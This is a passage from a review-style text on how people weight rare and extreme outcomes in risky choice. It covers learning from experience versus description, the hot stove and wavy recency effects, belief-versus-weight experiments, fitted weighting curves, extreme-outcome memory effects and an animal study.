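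Some of the effect seems to carry over from one gamble to another. About half of the students played the five rounds without feedback for all 30 problems before returning to each problem for the remaining rounds. By the time they reached round 6 of a typical problem, they had played about 15 others with feedback. In that round, they were less inclined to overweight the rare outcome than students who had come straight from round 5, although neither group had yet seen a result from that gamble.

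The experiment does not fully support the idea that experience reverses an initial overweighting. Before feedback, the students showed no overweighting of the rare loss of 20, or of the rare prizes of 20 and 100 that came with a sure 1. Only the prize of 101 attracted a majority, and 55% is not reliably different from half. Erev and colleagues suggest that people overweight a described outcome more the rarer it is, since Kahneman and Tversky had used a probability of 1 in 1,000. Their own data fit this suggestion, as students gambled before feedback on prizes with a probability of .01 in 51% of choices and on the prize with a probability of .05 in 39%. Knowing that they would choose repeatedly had not made the students discount rare outcomes, as another 60 students who made each choice only once overweighted them no more.

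The last row of the table shows a limit to underweighting. A person who ignored the loss of 20 completely would compare a sure 20 with a sure 19 and take the gamble, but only about a fifth of choices went that way. With a weight of $w$ on the loss, and money counted at face value, the gamble is worth

$$20(1-w) - 20w = 20 - 40w$$

This is more than 19 only if $w$ is below .025, a quarter of the true probability of .10. Most choices therefore reflect a weight above .025, unless the students feared losses more than face value implies. The rare-loss gamble, by comparison, is attractive at any weight below .09. Experience makes people choose as if the loss were less likely, but most still take the safe option when it is clearly better on average.

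Erev applies these findings to fines. Kahneman and Tversky's results suggest that a fine of 5,000 for one violation in 1,000 would deter people more than a fine of 5 every time, because people who read about the large fine give it too much weight. But drivers who speed every day soon have experience too, and with the rare fine, most of their trips go unpunished. The results from the feedback rounds suggest that the small, certain fine would deter them more, although the experiment only involved gambles with small stakes.

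### Partial feedback and the hot stove

Someone who sells a share can still follow its price, so investing resembles full feedback. Taking a medicine resembles partial feedback, because a patient who stops after a bad reaction never finds out how the next dose would have gone.

Suppose someone plays the rare-loss gamble with partial feedback until their average payoff falls below 0, then switches permanently to the sure 0. A loss on any of the first ten plays would bring the average below 0, and the chance of at least one such loss is 65%. About two in three people would therefore switch by the tenth play and never see later gains that might have changed their minds. With full feedback, they would still see the gamble's payoffs after switching. If the loss came on the fifth play, seven gains in a row would bring the average back above 0, and the chance of that is 48%.

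Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People who overestimate a gamble keep playing and discover their mistake, but people who underestimate it stop playing and no longer see the results that could correct them. Partial feedback therefore makes people avoid risky options more than a complete record would justify.

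For rare gains, the hot stove effect adds to underweighting. People who try a gamble that usually disappoints will mostly leave before the prize appears, so they never discover it. For rare losses, the two tendencies oppose each other. Most people like the gamble too much because it usually pays, but some who have just lost will stay away. In Barron and Erev's experiment, people with only partial feedback still took the gamble with the rare loss 61% of the time, so the hot stove effect did not cancel out underweighting. The students with full feedback gambled on a rare loss at a similar rate, though the payoffs and the number of rounds were different.

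Choices are harder to interpret when feedback is partial. People see only the payoff of the button they press, so some may take a gamble out of curiosity about what it pays. With full feedback, they see both payoffs whichever button they press, so their choices are a better guide to what they prefer.

Konstantinidis (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, studied risky options that became more or less rewarding during the session. People had more trouble detecting improvements than deteriorations, even when they saw the payoffs of both options, so missing information is not the whole problem. Perhaps people who have given up on a risk pay less attention to it even when its results are in view, although the choices alone cannot show where people were looking.

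### The wave after a rare outcome

Experiments with repeated choices let researchers follow how the reaction to a rare outcome develops, which they cannot do in the sampling paradigm because each person makes only one choice per problem. Intuitively, one would expect people to react most strongly in the next round, avoiding a gamble that has just lost or seeking one that has just won, and the reaction to fade after that.

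Erev analyses data from 128 people in two experiments. Each person chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, one that always paid 0 and one with a gamble that had a rare, extreme outcome. After every round they saw what both buttons had paid. For each number of rounds after an outcome, the analysis measures people's reaction by subtracting how often they chose the gamble if the outcome had been a loss from how often they chose it if the outcome had been a gain.

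Three rounds after an outcome, people were more willing to gamble if it had been a loss than if it had been a gain. The difference in willingness to gamble (after a gain minus after a loss) was lowest at that point, peaked 11 to 16 rounds after the outcome, and then fell again. Researchers call this pattern wavy recency.

In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) started from the idea that people rely on past rounds that followed a similar sequence of outcomes. They used this idea to predict a wavy recency effect before they looked for one. Published data supported the prediction, though the wave was more pronounced than predicted.

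The wave is awkward for any theory in which memories simply fade. In a standard version of such a theory, a person keeps a running impression of the gamble and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(x_t - V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the impression before round $t$, $x_t$ is the gamble's payoff in that round, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the impression moves. An outcome from $k$ rounds ago then has a weight of

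$$\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is .2, the outcome has a weight of .20 in the next round, .13 after 3 rounds and .02 after 11. A different $\alpha$ changes the speed of the decline, but the weight always shrinks every round and never drops below zero. The theory therefore predicts the strongest reaction in the next round, but in the data it comes more than ten rounds later. The theory also cannot produce a reaction in the wrong direction. Differences between people cannot explain the delay, because an average of many declining curves also declines.

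Optional stopping may explain the recency effect in free sampling, but it also cannot explain the wave, because the experimenters fixed the number of rounds. The gambler's fallacy is a more promising explanation. People who believe that a loss makes another one less likely for a while would return to the gamble soon after losing, and they would become cautious again if they also felt after a long gap that a loss was due. This explanation depends on people's beliefs about sequences, which an explanation based on fading memory does not include.

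The wavy recency effect varies with the outcome and the feedback. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, analysed a large set of learning experiments. After a gamble paid off with a rare gain, people chose it fairly often in the next round, least often in the round after that, and then increasingly often for about 15 rounds before the rate fell again. After rare losses, they found a wave with full feedback but not with partial feedback. They attribute these differences to a combination of a search for patterns, the hot stove effect, and a tendency to switch options after any surprise.

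Models that give more weight to recent outcomes still describe part of what people do. Konstantinidis fitted three models to people's choices, and in all of them this weighting was important for how people adapted when the payoffs changed. Such a model may follow people's gradual shift from one option to the other over many rounds and still miss their reaction to a single loss. Findings on reactions to rare events also conflict. *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience*, which analyses 3 million choices by 8,000 people, reports earlier findings both that people repeat their choice after a rare positive event and that they avoid it.

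Researchers also disagree about what the wave means. Eldad Yechiam and co-authors argued in 2017 that people vary their choices in these experiments because they are unsure what they prefer. Plonsky and Teodorescu replied that people were responding to patterns they thought they saw, and pointed to an apparent wave in Yechiam's own data. Yechiam's side rejected this explanation in *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*. Still, the wave seems to occur in data that another team collected for a different purpose, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the experiments where it was first found.

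## Experiments that separate belief from weight

Someone who keeps taking a gamble with a rare loss may underestimate the probability of the loss or give the loss too little weight, and choices alone cannot show which. To find out, experimenters have to ask people to estimate the probability while they are choosing.

People can greatly overstate rare dangers when asked about them. Americans in one survey put a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer at 38% on average, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%. Teenagers in another put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was 0.04%. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1998 that people first judge how likely an event is and then weight that judgment as they would weight stated odds. Anyone who did this would exaggerate the chance of a rare loss when judging it and again when weighting it, and would avoid a gamble that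 risked one.

### Overestimating and underweighting at the same time

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, collected probability estimates and choices from the same people. Twenty-four Technion students chose between two unmarked buttons for 100 rounds, with full feedback. One button always lost 3 points. The other lost 20 points with probability .15 and otherwise nothing, so both lost 3 points a round on average. From round 51 on, the students also estimated, after every choice, the chance that the 20-point loss would appear in the next round.

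The students' estimates of the probability of the loss averaged .27, although it had occurred in only about .16 of the rounds they had seen. At a probability of .27, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice the sure loss. The students still took the gamble in 80% of those rounds.

Such averages could come from two groups, one that overestimates the loss and one that underweights it. But 15 of the 24 students made choices that conflicted with their own estimates, and all 15 overestimated the loss while mostly taking the gamble.

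Barron and Yechiam repeated the experiment with 40 students and 400 rounds, using payoffs that were all losses for some students and all gains for the others. The bad outcome again had a probability of .15. The students estimated it at .22 on average, but 81% of their choices were for the button that could produce it. Half of them overestimated the probability but underweighted it in their choices. Another 13 underestimated the probability and took the gamble, so their choices agreed with their beliefs. In a third experiment, the rare outcome was a prize of 18, and the alternative was a sure 2.7. All 20 students overestimated the chance of the prize but mostly chose the sure amount, so the overestimation is not limited to bad outcomes.

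Beliefs still influenced choices. Among the 40 students, those who gave higher estimates of the bad outcome's probability gambled less, with a correlation of −.48. Barron and Yechiam warn that a high correlation does not show that estimates are accurate. Someone whose estimates followed the prospect-theory curve exactly would overestimate every small probability, yet their estimates would have a correlation of .98 with the true values. The correlation of .97 that Fox and Hadar reported between what students had seen and what they estimated therefore does not rule out systematic overestimation.

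In the first experiment, the students put the chance of another loss at .18 right after a loss and at .28 after a round without one. Yet they took the gamble less often after a loss, in 56% of rounds compared with 77% of the others. Barron and Yechiam call this the contingent recency effect. It is too weak to explain the main result, because even right after a loss the students overestimated the chance of another and still took the gamble more often than not. In the second experiment, only 11 of 40 students both gave lower estimates and gambled less after a loss, and 5 did the opposite.

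Barron and Yechiam then looked for the same split in people's reactions to terrorism. Between September 2000 and August 2002, suicide bombers attacked in Israel on 71 out of 700 days. In the summer of 2002, 43 students rated how cautious they had been on different kinds of day, and 42 others rated how likely an attack had been, both from 1 to 5. Caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The rated likelihood of an attack showed the opposite pattern, averaging 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a quiet day. Attacks were almost twice as common on the day after an attack, though that could be due to chance. If the pattern was real, the students' caution matched the actual risk better than their beliefs did.

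This study relies on students' memories of their own caution, and no student answered both questions. The ratings were relative, so they cannot show whether students overestimated or underweighted the danger overall. They support only the finding that people can feel safer and act more carefully after the same event.

### Choices that bet on a pattern

A person who expects to lose 5.4 points on the gamble but takes it to avoid losing 3 seems to contradict themselves. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, doubted that this is a contradiction, because the expected loss is an average over many rounds, while people make each choice in a particular round.

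Suppose a student puts the chance of a loss at 10% in four rounds out of five and at 80% in the fifth, when a loss seems due. The average estimate is 24%, well above the true 15%. In the first four rounds, the student expects to lose 2 points on average by gambling, so they gamble rather than accept a sure loss of 3. In the fifth, they expect to lose 16 points by gambling, so they take the sure loss. Much like Barron and Yechiam's students, this student overestimates the chance of a loss on average and gambles 80% of the time, yet every choice is consistent with the student's beliefs.

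The student's only mistake is thinking that the rounds follow a pattern. This belief makes a person's estimates swing up and down. When the true chance is 15%, an estimate can be at most 15 points too low but up to 85 points too high, so estimates that swing widely tend to average out too high. The same belief makes the gamble look good in most rounds, because the person usually expects the common outcome.

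Szollosi and colleagues ran three experiments with 412 people at the University of New South Wales, based on Barron and Yechiam's first experiment. After 40 rounds in which they only made choices, participants estimated the chance of the loss before each of the next 80 choices. The estimates were again too high, and the gamble was again popular. The estimates also followed the wavy recency pattern that other researchers had found in choices, staying low for about five rounds after a loss and then rising.

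Szollosi and colleagues fitted simple curves to each person's estimates of the chance of a loss in the two larger experiments. As more rounds passed since the last loss, the estimates of 51% of participants rose and then fell, and those of another 26% rose steadily. The remaining 23% gave estimates that did not depend on when the last loss had occurred, which is correct for a random sequence. Most participants (83%) were less likely to take the gamble in rounds when their estimate was higher.

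At the end, the experimenters asked people how many losses they had seen. The average answer was about 15, and the actual number was 18 in 120 rounds. People who had overestimated the risk round by round therefore remembered its frequency fairly well, and if anything slightly underestimated it. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, found that people who had learned about a gamble by drawing from it made smaller errors when they reported its chances as a frequency than as a percentage.

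Szollosi and colleagues also paid some participants only for their choices, some for both choices and accurate estimates, and some only for accurate estimates, without having them make choices. Estimates came closer to 15% the more the pay depended on them. Participants paid for both also gambled more than those paid only for choices, clearly so in the largest experiment. That makes sense if choices follow beliefs, since people who think the loss is less likely have more reason to risk it.

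The explanation has weaknesses. Barron and Yechiam's students became more careful right after a loss, when belief in a pattern should have made them bolder. Asking about the next round 80 times may also encourage people to look for a pattern, although earlier experiments found the wave in choices without asking for estimates. And the explanation can hardly apply to people who choose only once. Barron and Ursino's students made only one paid draw, so they had no sequence to predict, but they still gave the unlikely prize less weight than students who had read the odds.

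In repeated choices, though, much of the apparent underweighting may come from people trying to predict when a rare loss will occur and avoid it. People who think they can predict the loss will not change their behaviour when told its true frequency, because they already roughly know it.

### Reading a weight off people's choices

Other researchers measure weights without asking for beliefs. They assume a formula with a few unknown numbers, which describe how fast extra money loses its value, how much people distort probabilities, and how consistently they pick the option they value more. A computer then finds the numbers that make the observed choices most likely. For the weight of a rare prize or loss, a common choice is Tversky and Kahneman's formula from 1992:

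$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability and $\gamma$ is the number to estimate. If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Small probabilities get too much weight when $\gamma$ is below 1 and too little when it is above 1.

When people learn by drawing outcomes, $p$ can mean either the true probability or the frequency they saw, and researchers can correctly describe the same choice as overweighting or underweighting depending on which they use. Suppose someone plays the rare-loss gamble 20 times, sees one loss, and gives the loss a weight of .08, which is low enough that they will take the gamble. They overweight the loss relative to the 5% frequency they saw but underweight it relative to its true probability of 10%.

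Most of the recent disputes concern weights measured against the frequencies people actually saw. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) re-examined two sets of earlier data and ran three new experiments. After controlling for sampling error, they found the reverse of the usual gap, in that people who drew outcomes overweighted small probabilities more than people who read the odds did. They attribute this to regression to the mean, because people remember frequencies inexactly, and an inexact memory of a small number is more likely to err upwards. The same idea explains why people's stated estimates of rare events are too high. David Kellen and co-authors reported a similar result in 2016. Both groups overweighted small probabilities, and those who drew outcomes did so more.

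In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur found the same reversal twice, with 219 students in Konstanz and 248 people online in the United States. But in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) found the usual gap with 214 students and 299 online workers. They also had a group that read a list of the outcomes someone else had drawn. The table shows the fitted values of $\gamma$ and the weight that each implies for a 10% chance of a prize.

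| Experiment | How people learned | $\gamma$ | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingebiel and Zhu | read the odds | .78 | .15 |
| Klingebiel and Zhu | read a record of draws | .94 | .11 |
| Klingebiel and Zhu | drew outcomes | 1.22 | .06 |
| Tiede and colleagues, Konstanz | read the odds | .81 | .14 |
| Tiede and colleagues, Konstanz | drew outcomes | .62 | .18 |
| Tiede and colleagues, online | read the odds | .74 | .16 |
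| Tiede and colleagues, online | drew outcomes | .58 | .19 |

Both studies used the frequencies that people had seen, so sampling error cannot explain why their results disagree. The groups that read the odds gave similar weights in all the experiments, but the weights in the groups that drew outcomes ranged from about half the probability to nearly double.

### Why the fitted curves disagree

All ten of Klingebiel and Zhu's problems included a sure thing as one option, whereas most of the 108 problems that Tiede and colleagues analysed were choices between two risky options. Wulff and colleagues had already found much smaller gaps for that kind of choice in the pooled data.

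Sure things create a problem that Glöckner and colleagues call information asymmetry. Someone who reads "3 for sure" knows that the option can pay nothing else. Someone who has pressed a button ten times and seen 3 each time can't be certain of this, especially if the other button has just paid two different amounts. They may suspect that the first button sometimes pays 0 and therefore choose the gamble. If the gamble pays 4 with probability .8 and 0 otherwise, the experimenter records that they underweighted its rare zero, even though they chose it because they thought the sure option could pay 0 too.

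Klingebiel and Zhu avoided this problem by telling everyone the possible outcomes and keeping each person's draws on the screen, and they still found the usual gap. They propose a further difference, which remains even when the numbers match. Imagine a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the manager knows that the chance of success is 20%, the new product is worth $2.4 million on average and is the better choice. If the manager has only seen one success in five launches by other firms, the true rate may be lower. The old product is better if the rate is below one in six, and the probability of this is

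$$P(\theta < 1/6) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 - 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx .26$$

provided that the manager considered every success rate $\theta$ equally likely beforehand. The manager who knows the rate has no reason to doubt that the new product is better, and the one who saw the five launches has some. In the experiments, people who had drawn outcomes or read a record of draws responded strongly to this kind of doubt. It also explained about a third of the gap, since the people who read a record of draws chose differently from those who read the same frequencies as exact odds.

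Whether such doubt makes people seem to underweight a rare event depends on the problem. When the true odds favour the option a person would choose by ignoring the rare event, doubt can only make that option less attractive. When the odds favour the other option, doubt makes people seem to ignore the event more often. A set of problems can therefore produce a positive gap, a negative one or none, depending on its mix of the two kinds.

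Doubt about the success rate can also justify choosing the riskier option. A manager who began with no idea of the rate and saw one success in five launches should expect a rate of 2 in 7, or 29%. The new product's average payoff would therefore look higher to this manager than to someone who knew the rate was 20%. A careful reasoner with a small sample will treat a rare event as more common than it was in the sample, so regression to the mean need not be a fault of memory.

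The number of draws matters too. The Konstanz students drew a median of 13 times per option, roughly twice as often as Hertwig and colleagues' students in 2004, so they were less likely to miss a rare outcome. Their problems included the six from 2004, and in five of these they overweighted rare outcomes more after drawing than after reading. In the online experiment, this was true of only two. The choice of problems therefore explains an important part of the disagreement, but not all of it.

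The curves can also make people's behaviour look more different than it is. For a choice between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 32, the model with the Konstanz students' average values predicts that 49% of those who read the odds and 57% of those who drew outcomes will gamble. The difference is modest, even though the two groups' curves clearly differ, because the model also treats the second group's choices as noisier. Klingebiel and Zhu's estimate of 1.22 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from .97 to 1.64 that includes 1, the value for no distortion. When they fitted the same model to the earlier data that Wulff and colleagues had pooled, $\gamma$ was .74 for people who read the odds and 1.04 for people who drew outcomes, so those who drew gave small probabilities about the right weight.

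### Four causes in one experiment

To separate the possible causes, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, introduced the differences between reading percentages and drawing cards one step at a time. They asked 198 people in Nottingham to value gambles presented as decks of 40 coloured cards. One group read the percentages. A second turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could consult a record of the cards while deciding. A third did the same but wasn't told that it had seen the whole deck. A fourth turned over all 40 cards and knew that this was the whole deck, but had no record. A fifth had a record but saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true percentages.

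The participants chose between each gamble and a sum of money, which the computer raised or lowered after each choice until the participant valued it about as much as the gamble. In the opening choices, where the sum equalled the gamble's expected value, the share of choices that fitted overweighting was 9.35 percentage points higher in the group that read than in all the groups that drew cards taken together, which is close to the average gap in earlier experiments. Each step away from reading lowered this share, but only one step, seeing too few cards of the rare colour, had an effect too large to put down to chance.

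Cubitt and colleagues then calculated weights from all the choices. The table gives the median weight of a small chance of winning £16. The last row covers only the people in the fifth group whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour.

| What people saw | 2.5% chance | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The percentages | .096 | .121 | .186 |
| All 40 cards, with a record | .041 | .100 | .145 |
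| All 40 cards, with a record, not told it was the whole deck | .048 | .070 | .090 |
| All 40 cards, no record | .019 | .061 | .065 |
| 18 cards, too few of the rare colour | .012 | .036 | .092 |

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that people with accurate information generally overweight rare events, whether they read about them or draw them. The table supports this for the groups with a record, apart from one weight that is slightly too low, but the support is weaker for people who had to rely on memory. They gave the 2.5% and 10% chances less weight than the true probabilities, but not reliably. Their weight for the 2.5% chance was reliably lower than that of the people who read the percentages. Part of the gap may therefore come from forgetting, and part from people's doubts about their own memory. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

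These experiments give good support for a gap between learning about rare events from descriptions and learning about them by drawing outcomes. The two lead to different choices in most of the experiments, and the gap takes its usual direction, with less weight on rare events after drawing, whenever people see too few of the rare outcomes or compare a gamble with a sure thing. Among people who drew outcomes, the weights come out too low, about right or too high, depending on the problems, the number of draws and the help people get in remembering them. The experiments therefore do not support a fixed curve for how experience makes people underweight rare events.

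### Weights that move with the task

If decisions from experience had their own weighting curve, small changes to the procedure should not alter it. In *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues changed only when people learned what a prize was worth. In four experiments, 489 students watched a robot arm draw red and blue balls from two boxes and then chose one box for a paid draw. Red balls were worth nothing. Some students saw the value of each blue ball as the robot drew it, while others learned it only when they had to choose. For everyone, the draws matched the proportions of red and blue balls in each box exactly.

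The students who learned the value late took more risks, mainly when the prize was unlikely. Hotaling and colleagues fitted a formula by Prelec, in which a parameter of 1 again means no distortion. They estimated it at 1.02 for students who had known the value all along and .69 for the others. With these estimates, the first group gives a 10% chance a weight of about .10 and the second a weight of about .17. Although both groups had learned the odds by drawing, the students who learned the value late chose much as people do after reading the odds.

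Hotaling and colleagues suggest that people who know the values can keep a running average of what each box pays without working out a probability. People who do not know the values have to remember how often blue came up and combine this with the value later, which is closer to what people do when they read the odds. Another possibility is that seeing the prize on the choice screen draws attention to the rare ball and makes it more prominent in memory. In two of the experiments, a tone and a flash marked the rare prize whenever the robot drew it. These cues lowered the fitted value from 1.06 to .75 for students who knew what the prize was worth, but had almost no effect on those who did not yet know. Marking a rare zero had no effect.

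The weight people give a rare outcome can also depend on the other option in the choice. Tiede and colleagues included a third group, who read about one option and drew outcomes from the other, much as a patient might compare a new medicine they know only from a leaflet with one they have taken for years. If description and experience each had their own weighting curve, this group should have weighted rare outcomes differently in the option they read about than in the one they sampled.

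In both experiments, the curves for the two options were too similar to tell apart, and a single curve for both fitted the choices better than two separate ones. In Konstanz, $\gamma$ was .72, between the .81 for reading and the .62 for drawing. People also showed no preference for the option they had read about or the one they had drawn from. Tiede and colleagues think that people describe the two options to themselves in the same terms so they can compare them.

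These people drew a median of 19 times from the one unknown option in Konstanz and 15 times online, so they seldom had a badly misleading sample. Tiede and colleagues simulated what would happen with fewer draws. After 20 draws per option, the gap between reading about the option with the rare outcome and drawing from it was only 1.5 percentage points. After five draws, the gap was 4.9 points, because more of the simulated people had seen too few rare outcomes.

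## When the rare outcome is also extreme

In the rare-loss gamble, the loss of 10 is both rare and the worst possible outcome. Disasters are also both rare and extreme. Most experiments on rare events vary how often an outcome occurs or how people learn about it, so they cannot isolate the effect of its size. A very large outcome might be more memorable, which could offset some of the underweighting caused by its rarity. To test this, researchers first studied outcomes that were extreme but not rare.

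### The pull of the best and worst outcomes

People who read a description of a 50/50 gamble usually take more risks to avoid losses than to win gains. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found the reverse among people who learned about such gambles by experience. Each outcome had a probability of .5, so neglect of rare events could not explain this.

Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch proposed that people give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced in a situation. They called this the extreme-outcome rule and tested it in four experiments, reprinted in Madan's doctoral thesis (2014). Students at the University of Alberta chose between pictures of doors hundreds of times and saw only the outcome of the door they chose. In the first experiment, some choices were between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of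 gaining 0 or 40. Others were between a sure loss of 20 and an even chance of losing 0 or 40. Of 28 students, 22 chose the risky door more often for gains than for losses, as they would if they gave extra weight to the 40-point gain and the 40-point loss.

The risky doors in that experiment all paid 0 half the time, so students might have neglected the zeros. The second experiment moved every payoff 5 points away from zero, and 29 of 34 students still took more risks with gains.

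The other two experiments kept the same choices but changed the other outcomes students met in the session. When some doors could win or lose 80, students took more risks with gains than with losses on those doors, but no longer did so on the doors that could win or lose 40. In the last experiment, one group met only gains, from 0 to 80. For them 0 was the worst outcome, and they were more cautious about the door that gave 0 or 40 than students had been in the first experiment, where 40 was the best outcome. Another group met only losses, so 0 was the best outcome, and they gambled more on the door that lost 0 or 40. Students were slightly cautious about a door that could give either 0 or 80, the worst and best outcomes, which suggests that the worst outcome counts a little more than the best.

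An extreme outcome in this research is therefore only the best or worst of a set. The students took part for course credit and lost only points. The effect in the first experiment was also modest, but it holds up in larger samples. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 students chose the risky door 18 to 25 percentage points more often when it could lead to the best outcome than when it could lead to the worst.

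### What people remember

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, attribute the extreme-outcome rule to memory. People must recall what a door has paid, and they recall the highest and lowest amounts most easily. In the usual test, students see each door again after making their choices, type the first number that comes to mind, and then estimate how often the door paid each amount. They tend to name an extreme amount first and overestimate how often it occurred. People with a stronger memory bias also have a stronger bias in their choices.

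The same thing happens when no gamble is involved. In two experiments in Madan's thesis, students learned by trial and error which words earned more points, and later recalled as many of the words as they could. They remembered the words worth the most and the fewest points better than those in between, although they had learned to avoid the ones worth the fewest.

In four experiments reported in *Living near the edge*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018) found that people remembered outcomes at or near the ends of the range better and gave them more weight. An outcome's rarity or distance from the other outcomes did not make it more memorable or increase its weight.

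Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), in *Biased confabulation in risky choice*, found that people were poor at recalling the exact amounts they had seen, and that their errors leaned towards the extremes. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, 277 people learned about safe and risky options, and still overweighted the extremes when they chose again without feedback up to a week later.

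The outcomes people see first may shape what they count as very good or very bad. Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues added a door that gave 5 or 95 points, more extreme than anything else in the session. It changed how students chose among the other doors when it was there from the start, but not when it appeared halfway through. But an extra door in a points game is weak evidence about how people respond to a shock after years of calm.

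*An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* offers a possible explanation besides memory, attributing a similar pattern to dopamine, a chemical that signals surprise in the brain. In this account, people become more willing to gamble at the moment they are offered something better than they expected. A model that overweighted extremes could also reproduce the choices, but the model comparison favoured the dopamine account. That account would explain the choices in these experiments but not the errors in what people later recall.

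### Rare and extreme at once

The 24.4% and 79.1% quoted in the opening section from *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* come from a group for whom the rare outcome, 40, was also the best or worst in the set. For a comparison group, 0 was the rare outcome and 40 the common one. In every choice, the sure amount equalled the gamble's expected value.

| Rare outcome | Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble |
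|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 4 | 40 with probability .1, otherwise 0 | 24.4% |
| Extreme | −4 | −40 with probability .1, otherwise 0 | 79.1% |
| Not extreme | 36 | 0 with probability .1, otherwise 40 | 91.3% |
| Not extreme | −36 | 0 with probability .1, otherwise −40 | 6.7% |

Both groups mostly chose as if the rare outcome would not happen, even when it was extreme. Extremity weakened this tendency by 12 percentage points when the rare outcome was worse than the sure option and by 18 points when it was better. Rarity therefore had a much larger effect than extremity.

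The comparison probably overstates the effect of a rare outcome's size. In the comparison group, the common outcome was the extreme one, so a pull towards extremes would have made those students neglect the rare 0 even more. The 12 and 18 points include both this effect and any extra attention that the other group paid to the rare 40, and the design cannot separate the two.

The result also suggests that random forgetting is not the full explanation. Someone who recalled three past outcomes at random would miss a 10% outcome 73% of the time, whether or not it was extreme, and so would choose the same way in both groups. A simulation in which people recall three outcomes, but are slightly more likely to recall extreme ones, matches the real choices more closely.

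### A tiny chance of losing everything

A .1 probability of losing 40 points is far from a disaster. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tried to get closer to one by telling people about chances as low as 1 in 10,000 of losing all their points. They used descriptions because hardly anyone would encounter such a rare event through experience. In their first experiment, 519 Americans recruited online started with 3,000 to 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and chose between two options.

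One group chose between an option with no possible loss and one that paid more but carried about a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. A slight majority chose the safe option. In the other group, both options could lose everything, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for one and 15 in 10,000 for the other, which paid more. A clear majority took the riskier option. The balance of expected values was the same in both groups, so the difference in choices came from whether a completely safe option was available.

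In both groups, people's choices also hardly changed with the number of points they had to lose, even though the riskier option was better on average for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for anyone with more.

Perfors and Van Dam then asked players for a rule that a computer would follow for 2,000 plays. Over that many plays, a risk of 15 in 10,000 per play has about a 95% chance of wiping out a player's points at least once, compared with about 18% for a risk of 1 in 10,000. When both options carried a risk, a small majority of those who stuck to a single option still picked the riskier one.

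A second experiment, with 485 people, made the risks about ten times larger, so the less risky option was now better at every level of points. The group that could lose everything with either option still preferred the riskier one for a single play, but split about evenly for 2,000 plays.

Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people notice whether a tiny risk exists but barely register its size. The safe option had some appeal, so people weren't treating a 1-in-1,000 risk as zero. But when both options carried a risk, people were less careful than they would have been if they had registered that one risk was fifteen times the other. Parents deciding about a vaccine may face a similar choice. A parent who thinks refusal is perfectly safe may give a 1-in-14,000 chance of a seizure a lot of weight, but much less after considering that the disease is risky too. Perfors and Van Dam suggest prompting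 parents to consider the disease's risk, but call the idea speculative.

At the start, participants could lose at most 70 cents. The instructions also used the word "everything" for the loss, which may have drawn attention away from the amounts. The experiments test how people treat a catastrophe that is described to them, and the result could differ for people who have lived through one.

### Animals that meet extreme outcomes

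Experiments can run much longer with animals than with people. In one experiment, 20 rats chose among four holes that gave sugar pellets or imposed waits, over 41 sessions of 20 minutes each. Some holes had a less than 1% chance of delivering a jackpot of 80 pellets. Some could impose a 240-second wait, a fifth of the session. Holes without the long wait had longer everyday waits, and holes with the jackpot gave smaller everyday rewards.

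Thirteen of the rats avoided the long wait almost completely but kept only part of their access to the jackpot. After a long wait, most rats became even more cautious for the next ten choices, but a jackpot had little effect. A standard learning model, which updates a running average, could reproduce this for most of the rats only with an extra weight on each option for exposure to extreme outcomes.

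These rats did the opposite of people who accept the rare-loss gamble because it usually pays. The difference may come from the size of the loss, the roughly 6,000 choices that each animal made, or the task itself, in which a rat could always avoid the long wait but could never guarantee a jackpot. Habit may also explain part of the result, because the hole that avoided the long wait and kept the jackpot was the one each rat had favoured in training. It cannot explain all of it, since the rats spread their choices over several holes.

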